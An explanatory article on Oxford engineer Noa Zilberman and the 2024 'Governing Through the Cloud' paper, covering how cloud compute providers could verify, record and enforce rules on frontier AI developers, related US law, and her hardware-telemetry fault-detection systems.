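# Noa Zilberman on cloud providers and the governance of AI

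## Zilberman's work and her part in the 2024 paper

Noa Zilberman is Professor of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford, where she leads the Computing Infrastructure Group. She designed network chips in industry before becoming an academic, and now studies the hardware and networks that AI runs on. In March 2024 she, Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and five others published *Governing Through the Cloud*. The paper argues that companies that provide large-scale computing for AI should help governments see what AI developers do and enforce rules on them.

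Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI development happens mostly inside private companies, and that governments often have to rely on what those companies report about themselves. But anyone who wants to build a very large model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, and often rents them. The company that owns the chips knows who is paying, keeps billing records and can switch the machines off. Heim and colleagues would give such companies four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, enforcing the rules.

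### From network chips to Oxford

Zilberman took her bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in electrical engineering at Tel-Aviv University. She first encountered AI as a master's student, when she and a colleague used download data from a file-sharing site to try to forecast which songs would do well in the US Billboard charts. She describes the project in the University of Oxford's *Noa Zilberman*, a 2026 profile in a series on women in AI. For her doctorate she instead modelled the evolution of the Internet, while also working in industry on Internet infrastructure and chip design. Her old biography at the University of Cambridge also lists a research post on DIMES, a Tel-Aviv project that mapped the Internet's structure.

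She spent more than 15 years in industry, at companies that included Lucent and Broadcom, according to *Noa Zilberman*, her lecturer biography from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc. Her last post was senior principal chip architect in Broadcom's network switching group. A switch takes in packets of data on one cable and sends each out on the right other one; in a data centre, switches connect the servers. Her group's page at the University of Oxford credits her with leading the hardware development of the first traffic manager to run at 100 gigabits per second. A traffic manager is circuitry that controls which packets wait, which go first and which are dropped when memory runs out. She also led the architecture of one of Broadcom's switching chips, the BCM88670. By then, large corporations had bought two startups she worked for, and she wanted to pick her own research questions.

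At Cambridge, where she held research fellowships from 2016 to 2019, she was chief architect of NetFPGA, an open-source project that gives researchers circuit boards for building and testing their own network hardware. The boards carry field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so researchers can try a new kind of switch in hardware without paying to have a chip made.

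She divides her work at Oxford into systems for AI, AI for systems, and the sustainability of AI. Much of the second area is in-network machine learning, which means running a trained model inside the switches and network cards that traffic already passes through. It began when she asked an undergraduate to investigate whether switches and routers, which do not use standard processors, could run AI algorithms directly. The first resulting paper was *Do Switches Dream of Machine Learning?* Recent publications listed on her department's page include work on detecting intrusions into networks of medical devices, predicting markets from lists of outstanding buy and sell orders, and the memory that large language models need while they answer requests.

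The same department page lists her as a full professor. Some other Oxford pages still list her as an associate professor, the title she held when the 2024 paper came out.

### Compute, and how companies rent it

"Compute" is the field's word for computing power, which engineers count in operations. An operation is a single calculation, usually the multiplication or addition of two numbers. Engineers measure the size of a job by its total operations and the speed of a machine by its operations per second. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and for clusters of machines capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

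A cluster exactly at the second threshold, running at peak speed, would reach the first after 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real machines run more slowly because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At 34 per cent of peak, the rate that Heim and colleagues assume in one of their estimates, the job would take about 34 days.

Nearly all of this arithmetic runs on AI accelerators, chips built to do AI's parallel calculations quickly. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An ordinary processor is good at working through varied instructions, whereas an accelerator has many small cores that apply the same simple step to whole arrays of numbers at once. This suits AI because neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and each multiplication breaks down into a vast number of small ones that can run side by side. A server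 holds several accelerators along with general-purpose processors and storage. Linked servers form a cluster, and a data centre houses the clusters and supplies power and cooling.

Two kinds of workload, or computing task, matter most for what follows:

- Training produces a model from data. For the largest models it is one job spread over tens of thousands of accelerators, which have to keep exchanging intermediate results, and so the network between them has to be fast.
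- Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A single answer needs little compute, but a model with many users can occupy a great deal of hardware.

Between the two, developers often refine a trained model on a smaller set of data. Heim and colleagues limit their proposals to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. The proposals therefore cover only a small number of customers.

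A developer who rents compute asks for a certain hardware configuration, and the provider assigns machines, meters their use and sends a bill. Some rentals run by the second or the hour and others for months. The developer brings its own code and data. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all sell compute this way. Heim and colleagues prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud" because it also covers a company such as Meta, which supplies compute mainly to its own teams. Otherwise an AI company could escape the rules by declaring its use internal. Their definition excludes services that only offer access to a ready-made model.

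The physical machine in the data centre is the host, and what the customer gets on it is the guest. The guest is usually a virtual machine, a software version of a complete computer with its own operating system. A container is a lighter kind of guest that isolates a program but shares the host's operating system. The provider runs software on the host, called a hypervisor, that creates the guests and divides the hardware among them. This lets several customers share one server without reaching each other's data. It also typically prevents the provider from inspecting the code and data inside a guest, and providers design their systems that way on purpose. They can still measure some things from outside, such as how much power the host draws and how much traffic enters and leaves it.

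Very large AI jobs are slightly different, because one customer normally has whole servers to itself. The provider may keep its hypervisor on those servers or hand them over as "bare metal", meaning the customer controls all the software. With bare metal, the provider can no longer monitor the machine through its own software, but it still controls the network.

Network engineers can contribute to this policy question. Legislators write rules about training runs and numbers of operations, and someone then has to work out from hardware readings whether a run of that size took place. Servers that train a model together must communicate, so the traffic between them is evidence about the job, and the provider can observe it even on bare metal. The executive order's definition of a reportable cluster included a network speed of more than 100 gigabits per second. The practical questions are how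 finely a switch can measure traffic at such speeds, how much measuring it reduces performance, and whether a customer could easily disguise the pattern. Legislators may well require a figure that no counter in the machine records, and people who have designed the counters are well placed to notice. Zilberman's research on monitoring addresses some of these questions.

### What her authorship shows

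Zilberman's name comes last of the eight. Heim and colleagues explain in a note on the paper's second page that they list the authors in approximately descending order of contribution. Last place therefore doesn't have the meaning it has in many laboratory sciences, where it belongs to the senior researcher who directed the work. The note also identifies the other seven as primary authors, defined as those who "contributed most significantly to the direction and content of the paper".

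According to the note, every author contributed ideas, writing or both, but being an author "does not imply agreement with every claim made in the paper". The note does not specify what Zilberman contributed.

The proposals belong to the paper's eight authors jointly, and no individual passage, whether a proposal or a reservation, can safely be attributed to Zilberman alone. She may have written some of the technical parts, but that is a guess based on her background. The paper has an appendix on how data centres work and several passages on measuring network traffic, which is her subject. She and Michael Osborne were the two authors from Oxford's engineering department, while most of the others listed affiliations with policy institutes or departments of politics and government. Some of the policy ideas can be traced to her co-authors. On customer checks, for instance, the paper draws on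 work that Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published in 2023. The eight offered their proposals as a conceptual model to start a debate and said that parts of it needed more evaluation.

On 26 April 2024 the Oxford Martin School, a research institute of the university, held a public event on the paper, *Governing through the cloud* (2024). Heim and Egan presented the work, and Zilberman then joined a panel with her co-author Robert Trager and Vili Lehdonvirta, a professor of economic sociology at the Oxford Internet Institute who did not work on the paper. The organisers asked what role providers such as Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud could play in AI governance, whether governments with competing interests could agree on a common scheme of oversight, and what could be learned from other industries. The school streamed the discussion and put up a video page three days later, *AI Governance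 Initiative Event* (2024). The announcement and the video page list the speakers and the questions but not the answers, so they are evidence of Zilberman's interest in the subject but not of her specific views.

She has remained connected with the field since the paper as a faculty affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which combines research and policy analysis on the risks of AI, including its misuse. The Initiative's biography of her, *Noa Zilberman*, lists the regulation of AI among her research subjects and describes her as a regular adviser to government and funding agencies on computing infrastructure. It does not name the agencies or record her advice.

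### Views she has stated herself

The best source for Zilberman's own opinions is the University of Oxford's 2026 profile of her. Her main complaint in it is that people who think about AI think only about algorithms. "AI is a lot more than algorithms," she says, and she counts chip design, system design, governance, policy and sustainability as parts of it. She points out that hardware and system design also affect how efficiently and reliably AI operates. The profile's writer paraphrases her as adding that trustworthy AI development has many stages and that the infrastructure layer often goes unexamined.

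That last remark is the closest she comes in the profile to the thesis of the 2024 paper, but it is much weaker. Someone who wants more attention to infrastructure might want governments to regulate AI through compute providers, or might only want better engineering standards or more research. Zilberman does not call in the profile for customer checks, reports to governments or a power to cut customers off.

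She is more definite about access, explaining that only a handful of companies can run the infrastructure that frontier AI requires because it is both expensive and scarce. She says fair access also depends on where the systems are and whether people have the skills to use AI tools. She asks how to open AI to everyone, whatever their skills, income or location.

Heim and colleagues see a use for the same concentration. They note that there are far fewer compute providers able to support frontier AI than banks, so a regulator who works through them has only a short list of companies to deal with. Outside the joint paper, Zilberman describes this concentration as a barrier, but in the paper she and her co-authors treat it as one of the things that make oversight practical. The two views are consistent, because one can regulate a concentrated industry while wishing it were less concentrated.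 She and her co-authors also warn that new duties could keep smaller firms out of the market and add to the power of the largest providers.

The two aims still conflict to some degree. Zilberman leads a project to make AI systems 1,000 times cheaper to run, and if it succeeds, more firms may be able to afford work that only a few can pay for now. That would improve access, but it would also give regulators more companies to watch and make a scheme that relies on a short list of providers harder to run.

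## Customer checks, records and enforcement by cloud providers

Governments often make private companies apply rules on their behalf. Airlines have to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. Banks have to know who their customers are and act against money laundering. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to be similar intermediaries between regulators and frontier AI developers. Developers would keep their own legal duties, but regulators would no longer have to rely on developers' word that they had complied.

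Cloud providers already do some work of this kind, since several countries require them to detect and report child sexual abuse material. One provider usually serves several AI companies, so a regulator can reach them all through it. Its usage figures also let it identify the few customers large enough to matter. Rented compute is easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can end a rental at any time, while a government can't recall a chip once it has left the country.

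### The four roles

In the first role, securing, the provider protects the developer's models and data from theft. It guards the building, updates the software built into the hardware, keeps customers' systems separate and runs firewalls, while customers look after their own staff, passwords and programs. The regulator receives no information here but could set minimum standards, as US regulators do for data centres that hold health or defence data. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but that present measures are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

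Record keeping means storing who the customers are and how much compute they use. Heim and colleagues called this highly feasible because providers already do most of it for billing and fraud prevention. The regulator might receive anonymised totals, which would show who in a country has access to compute. It could also ask for a particular customer's records during an investigation. After an accident involving an AI system, the records would help trace who built it. Most of the detail would stay with the provider, although regulators might want automatic reports of the largest training runs.

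Verification takes more effort, because the provider has to confirm the customer's identity and compare the declared use with readings from the hardware (see the next section). Occasional checks might be enough for less risky customers, with continuous monitoring for the others. The provider tells the regulator about a customer if it finds a discrepancy or if the regulator asks, for instance because a powerful model has appeared that nobody reported. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably verify identities, recognise large training jobs and estimate their size. Providers can't currently check which data went into a model without reading the customer's files.

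As an enforcer, the provider can close an account, slow or stop a job, or withhold machines until the developer shows it has the necessary approval. It would report the violation to the regulator, which could also order a cut-off based on police intelligence. Heim and colleagues rated this highly feasible because providers routinely close accounts. Blocking one particular model is much harder, again because the provider can't see what is running.

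### Know-your-customer checks

The paper builds on the customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which adapts the know-your-customer (KYC) rules of banking. Those rules require a bank to establish who a client is and who owns or controls it.

The checks would apply only above a threshold, expressed as a total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached it. Providers bill by the chip-hour and know which chips they have supplied, so they can estimate, without looking at a customer's code, how many operations it has bought. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less than the threshold and a few use far more.

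The threshold would need regular revision. Compute for leading models was doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed number would catch more developers each year, while better algorithms might let a dangerous model stay below it. The threshold's effect also depends on whether the rule counts a customer's total use or a single training run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the training itself. A developer whose training run uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations might therefore buy between 1 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ in all, which would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ if the rule counted total use but not if it counted only the training run.

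Providers already hold a lot of identity data, including names, addresses, bank details, tax numbers and the locations from which people log in, but customers can fake much of it. Egan and Heim therefore propose that providers ask large customers for proof of incorporation and a list of directors, and check the answers against government registries. Providers would also have to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The US definition that Egan and Heim cite covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the ownership. Identifying these owners is meant to expose shell companies, which criminals use in banking to hide who is behind a payment.

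Heim and colleagues add that some customers may need what banks call enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company or its owners. This would be far too expensive to do for every cloud account but is reasonable for a few dozen very large ones.

Egan and Heim also want the government to define a profile of high-risk customers. It might cover customers with unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for much more compute than today's leading models need. It might also cover companies on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations that face export restrictions. A provider would report any customer that matched the profile.

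### One customer's request

Suppose a new AI company asks a provider for 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for 90 days. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about this much hardware running at 34 per cent of peak speed. If the KYC threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, the provider can tell from the order that the customer will reach it. Customers normally negotiate purchases of this size with a sales team, so the provider has time to check the customer before signing a contract.

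A company tells a cloud provider that it will train a language model and sends its documents. The provider finds the directors in a government registry, but also finds that a holding company owns 40 per cent of the shares, and asks who owns the holding company. If the owners are identifiable and raise no concerns, and the company can show that it has notified the government of the training run, the provider approves the request and keeps the records. If the company names the owners but can't explain where their money comes from, the provider reports the case to the government and may withhold the machines until it gets an answer. If the holding company is on the Entity List, the provider refuses the request, because Egan and Heim's proposed export rule would require a licence for the sale. It keeps a record of the refusal in case investigators need it.

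The company might instead rent the same machines a week at a time without stating a total. The provider would then add up the chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. At a steady rate, those warnings would come on days 45 and 72, and the second would leave 18 days to finish the checks. If the company reached the threshold without passing them, the provider would end the company's access.

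Monitoring continues after approval. If a customer said it would only run a finished model but the hardware readings looked like training, the provider would ask for an explanation, as a bank does about an odd transfer. It could limit the customer's machines while it waited for an answer, or refer the case to the regulator.

### Executive Order 14110 as a test case

Heim and colleagues used Executive Order 14110 to show how far US policy had already adopted this model. Developers whose training runs passed 10²⁶ operations also had to report their safety test results and the measures protecting the finished model. Owners of clusters above the 10²⁰ threshold had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Providers had to identify foreign customers who trained frontier models and report them to the Commerce Department.

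The cluster threshold was high relative to the training threshold. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, at 34 per cent of peak speed, needs a peak capacity of about 10²⁶ / (0.34 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) = 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A developer could therefore do a reportable run on a cluster less than half the reportable size. Heim and colleagues accepted that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training, but thought it would still help the government find the main companies.

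In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the duties on providers into effect. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run a customer identification programme for all foreign customers, however little compute they used. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, pointed out that other industries already had similar requirements. A report on a foreign training run would have contained the customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, IP addresses and source of payment, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Providers would have had to report even if they were only aware of a high probability that such training would result, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

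Heim and colleagues mainly wanted to add checks on domestic developers of frontier AI. A dangerous model could come as easily from an American company as from a foreign one, but under the order American companies reported their own training runs and no provider had to confirm the figures. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to identify domestic customers above the threshold too, and to keep records that the government could use to check the developers' reports.

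Heim and colleagues also wanted a power to stop a training run. The proposed rule let the government restrict service to foreign customers with a pattern of malicious hacking, but gave it no explicit power over a foreign customer whose model might become dangerous later, and none over Americans. They thought a power to stop training runs would probably require new legislation, because the emergency powers behind the rule apply only to foreigners. They wanted formal rules on who may use compute at a given scale, and suggested an appeals process for developers who lose access.

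### The law since 2025

When President Trump revoked the order, he removed the legal basis for reporting foreign training runs. The proposed rule also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which called for identity checks to keep foreign hackers off US cloud services. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, described the rule as proposed but not enacted. A January 2026 draft prepared for the U.S. Congress (2026) would have directed the Commerce Department to make providers verify their foreign customers, which suggests that the rule was still not in force. In March 2026 the department withdrew a separate draft rule on permits for chip exports, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) explains.

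Congress has since concentrated on export controls. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), BIS does not treat cloud computing as an export, so a foreign company barred from buying a controlled chip may still be able to rent one. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote use. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) notes that an earlier version passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate, and that the industry expects the new one to bring stricter identity checks and higher costs. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for it in late June, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

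US law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving customer records to the government, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, so a provider that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk. Another bill, U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), introduced on 30 June, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Heim and colleagues had in mind a duty to report, which would go much further.

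None of these bills would create the domestic checks that Heim and colleagues wanted. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, but these laws regulate model development. A federal draft described in Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) would override them for three years.

The best-known European rules also apply to developers. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, while the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Cloud providers in Europe have other duties, such as those on data protection, terrorist content and energy reporting. Ansari finds that the US, the EU and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that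 none has an independent technical way to check them.

### Privacy and constitutional limits

Customers choose cloud providers partly because the providers promise not to look at their data. The US Constitution also limits what the government can make a provider do. Lu considers the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the First, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced.

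Lu argues that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect billing records and usage figures, because customers give this information to the provider in the ordinary course of business. The Supreme Court took the same view of dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Lu thinks encrypted files would remain protected because the customer has taken steps to hide them, although the courts have not settled the question. A provider that searches files for its own business reasons is a private party, but if a law compels the search, a court may treat the provider as an agent of the government and hold it to the same limits as the police.

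Lu expects courts to find that the First Amendment allows a duty to report plain facts, such as when a training run took place and how much compute it used. The proposed rule included a duty to judge whether a model could help hackers, which is more doubtful because it requires an opinion. Lu thinks a requirement to write software that breaks customers' encryption would probably be unconstitutional.

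Heim and colleagues had already avoided most of these problems. They rejected direct access to customers' code and data, relied mostly on information that providers already collect, and suggested that providers report only on reasonable suspicion of a violation. They also pointed out that these customers are large companies, whereas privacy law mainly protects individuals. If Lu is right, the core of their scheme would probably survive a challenge in court. But Lu also observes that a regulator can do less with less information. The number of operations used in training doesn't show what a model is for or whether it is dangerous.

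### Checking the providers

A compute provider may well have a stake in hiding a customer's crimes, whereas a bank usually has none. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Heim and colleagues also point to Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. They admit that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both sides profit from rapid progress. This is the most serious objection to the scheme, because it applies to several of the developers that are most important to cover.

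They suggest adding outside scrutiny through direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, rules to keep providers independent of their customers, and competition law against the closest partnerships. These measures might work, but they require the government to investigate for itself, and using an intermediary was meant to spare it much of that work.

Independent providers would need supervision too. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks and a registry of advanced chips, which would make it harder to hide a cluster. Governments might also license providers, as they license water and energy companies, and withdraw licences from those that ignored their duties.

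Egan and Heim want substantial penalties from the start, and cite US banking as evidence. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim also suggest paying employees who report violations. The Senate has taken up a related idea for chip smuggling in the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. According to the act's text in the Congressional Record, people who report export violations play a significant role in enforcement.

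### Small firms and customers abroad

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. If complying with AI rules were proportionally as expensive, only the largest providers might be able to afford it. Heim and colleagues reply that the rules would apply only to workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more, and they expect little effect on competition. Their argument is convincing for customers but less so for providers, since a small provider might have to build a whole compliance department to win its first frontier customer. Heim and colleagues suggest that public bodies could help by setting standards and supporting free software for the checks.

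Customers could also move their work to a country without checks, which is easy when they already use the machines remotely. In the short run, Egan and Heim rely on the strength of the United States, whose technology companies own most of the world's large data centres. In the long run, they want an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The Task Force publishes standards that its members write into national law. It also names countries that fail to meet them and calls on members to treat customers from those countries with extra caution.

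A similar body for compute could align national rules and help governments share information. Heim and colleagues suggest giving it some force through a "club", in which only countries that adopted the checks could buy the most advanced chips. For close allies, they propose that a US provider report a foreign customer to the customer's own government. This might avoid some of the privacy disputes that have repeatedly disrupted data agreements between the US and the EU.

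Agreement would be harder to reach than in banking. Most governments want to stop terrorists from moving money, but some might prefer to attract AI companies with lighter rules, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. The club would also work only while the United States and its allies stayed ahead in making chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the club could damage the American chip industry, and so weaken the lead that the plan depends on.

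## What a provider can tell about a customer's workload

To check what a customer has declared, a provider needs its own evidence of what the machines are doing. Heim and colleagues used public documents and six interviews with large and small providers to survey the evidence that providers have. They looked for ways to identify the kind of task (workload classification) and determine how many operations it uses (compute accounting) without opening the customer's files.

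### Layers of evidence

Apart from identity data, the evidence comes in four layers:

| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Chips and network requested, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Readings from single machines | How busy the accelerators' cores and memory are | Some do | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
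| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Unclear |

Billing records give a provider rough but reliable information about a customer's workload. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network probably wants to train a large model, and can't hide the request from the provider that has to fill it.

Providers monitor their clusters to keep the equipment working. Power draw rises when accelerators are working, and its pattern over time may help distinguish training from inference. Providers can also measure traffic between servers and traffic to and from the Internet. A large training run needs little outside contact, whereas a model that serves the public constantly exchanges data with its users.

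Readings from single machines give more detail. An accelerator's cores tend to be steadily busy during training, while their load usually varies during inference. Counters in the chip can also record the precision of the numbers used, which helps distinguish AI work from scientific computing because AI often uses less precise numbers. Providers rarely collect this much detail about one customer, and Heim and colleagues think they would have to explain the practice clearly in their terms of service. These readings are hard to get on bare metal.

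The most direct sign of training would be repeated changes in the model's weights, the numbers it learns from data, because inference doesn't change them. But providers have no tool that detects these changes from outside. They also can't check which dataset was used to train a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

Confidential computing might let customers prove such facts without handing over their files. Many recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner can't read. The hardware can sign a statement about the program running there. A developer could run a safety test in this area and send the regulator the result, with evidence that the agreed test produced it, without revealing the model.

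Heim and colleagues thought the same approach might prove that a developer had not used a certain dataset, or how much compute a training run took. In 2024 this work was less developed than the work on testing finished models, and neither had been fully tried commercially. The approach also needs the customer's cooperation, and a proof about one workload gives no information about another. But it has a diplomatic advantage, because no government can force a provider to hand over data that the provider can't read.

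### Counting operations

A provider can estimate a customer's compute from its billing records with a simple formula:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. In an example from Heim and colleagues, 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. They don't state the chips' peak speed, but it can be calculated from these figures as about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip.

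The peak usually quoted for the H100's SXM version, at the 16-bit precision common in training, is higher, at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴. With that figure the example becomes:

60,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

About 38,000 chips would then be enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in the same time. If a law sets duties at a fixed number of operations, two providers could fill identical orders and disagree about whether the customer had reached the threshold. A regulator would therefore have to specify the peak figure and the number format as well as the threshold.

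The result estimates the total computation the customer did on those machines, whether it trained one large model, trained several small ones, or mostly answered requests. No single workload can have used more than the total, so if the total is below the threshold, the provider can rule out a reportable run on its own machines without classifying the workloads. This reasoning fails if the assumed utilisation is too low. Only an assumption of 100 per cent utilisation gives a firm upper limit, about 4.6 × 10²⁶ in this example, but a provider that used it would have to investigate many more customers.

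Measurements can narrow the range. Counters in the accelerators record how many instructions they execute, and memory traffic also indicates how much they have calculated. Power draw is a weaker guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work, although a provider can calibrate it for a given chip. Even a precise count is only an upper bound for one workload, since the provider can't be sure that every operation belonged to it.

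Ansari rated billing records as ready for use in April 2026, but thought tamper-resistant counters still needed research. He cited an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely.

Compute accounting could also help to verify treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a proposal in which a data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check that the chip-hours left unaccounted for were too few for a forbidden training run. If a cluster could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a period and inspectors had confirmed 1.2 × 10²⁶ of them as permitted work, the remaining 0.4 × 10²⁶ would be too few for a secret run of 10²⁶. Inspectors might confirm the register by rerunning parts of the declared work in a data centre that all sides trusted, though this would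 be hard to arrange.

### Recognising training

The size of a workload is the easiest clue to what a customer is doing, and it lets a provider ignore nearly all its customers. For the rest, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider list the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model, then run known workloads on them and record the readings. The provider could use these readings to set simple thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Customers would declare what they intended to run, the provider would use the classifier to check the declaration, and staff would look into unclear cases.

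The early evidence for such classifiers came from a university cluster. The data in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) included processor load, memory use and GPU temperature from jobs that ran ten kinds of neural network, including image and language models. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers trained on the MIT data distinguished the ten kinds with 95 per cent accuracy. Other research on high-performance computing had achieved nearly the same accuracy, in some cases using only power draw.

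Heim and colleagues had three reservations about these results. Researchers had mostly produced the labelled data by running the jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were probably more uniform than those of real customers. The experiments covered few hardware configurations and scales. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Telling ten known networks apart is also easier than recognising frontier training among everything a cloud provider's customers run.

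Because frontier training is rare, a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 1,000 workloads are frontier training, and that the classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of both kinds of workload. On average, it would catch 9.5 of the 10 but also flag 5 per cent of the other 990, or 49.5, so about five in six alarms would be false. Cutting the false-positive rate to 3 per cent would still leave about 30 false alarms.

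Filtering by size first greatly reduces false alarms. If only 20 of the 1,000 workloads use enough hardware for frontier training, and they include all 10 real cases, the same classifier would produce 0.5 false alarms on average, which the provider could investigate by asking the customer. But the filter doesn't help with large customers who run inference on the same hardware that others use for training, so the classifier has to be accurate for those customers.

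Later experiments tested directly whether training can be told apart from inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used routine GPU readings to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and a false-positive rate of about 3 per cent, but accuracy was 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe on the power cables of a single GPU. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models the classifier had not been trained on.

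Power readings for a whole building may also reveal AI training. In each step of a large training run, the accelerators calculate together and then exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

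A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so if each period counted separately, a data centre that did no large-scale training would still set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence over longer periods. Other workloads with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm. The researchers had no measurements from a real facility to test the method on.

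An outside meter would be particularly useful when the provider and the developer are the same company. Such a company could falsify readings from its own software, but a regulator could own the meter and protect it from interference.

### Zilberman's Unveil system

Zilberman's own experiments on monitoring had a different aim, which was to help cloud operators find faults that slow a job without stopping it, such as a GPU that gets too little power. Most tools for this need access to the customer's software, which the operator doesn't have. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry*, argued that hardware readings are enough. The team, which includes Zilberman, studied more than 30 AI models and built Reveal, which looks for unusual behaviour using only data from the host. While running a DeepSeek language model, they found five configuration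 problems and made the job 5.97 per cent faster.

In November 2026 the same four researchers published a successor, Unveil, which can also identify a fault and often repair it. It works in five steps:

1. On each host, Unveil takes about 400 readings every tenth of a second, including processor load, GPU power and network traffic. The researchers began with about 700 and removed those that largely duplicated others.
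2. It groups the readings into overlapping three-second windows and calculates statistics for each, such as the average and the variance.
3. Three detectors compare each window with earlier ones from the same run. If at least two find it unusual, Unveil flags it.
4. It gives each flagged window a fingerprint, which lists the three types of reading that deviated most and how they deviated. The fingerprint leaves out the actual values, so that it can work on different hardware.
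5. It looks for the fingerprint in a library of known faults. If at least two of the three parts match, it runs the repair script that engineers have prepared.

Unveil compares a job with its own recent past, so the operator doesn't need a recording of the same job running normally, which would be hard to make without seeing what the customer is running. But Unveil can miss a fault that is there from the start and never changes.

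Chen and colleagues built the library by causing faults on a small cluster with four V100s, an older Nvidia GPU, and then tested it on 16 newer L40S GPUs. In one test they restricted the GPUs' power while the machines ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 7 per cent, and the time within which 95 per cent of requests began to receive an answer rose 2.3-fold to 857 milliseconds. Unveil detected the problem within 34 seconds and ran the right script, and the fingerprint disappeared. Undoing the fault returns throughput and waiting time to their earlier levels.

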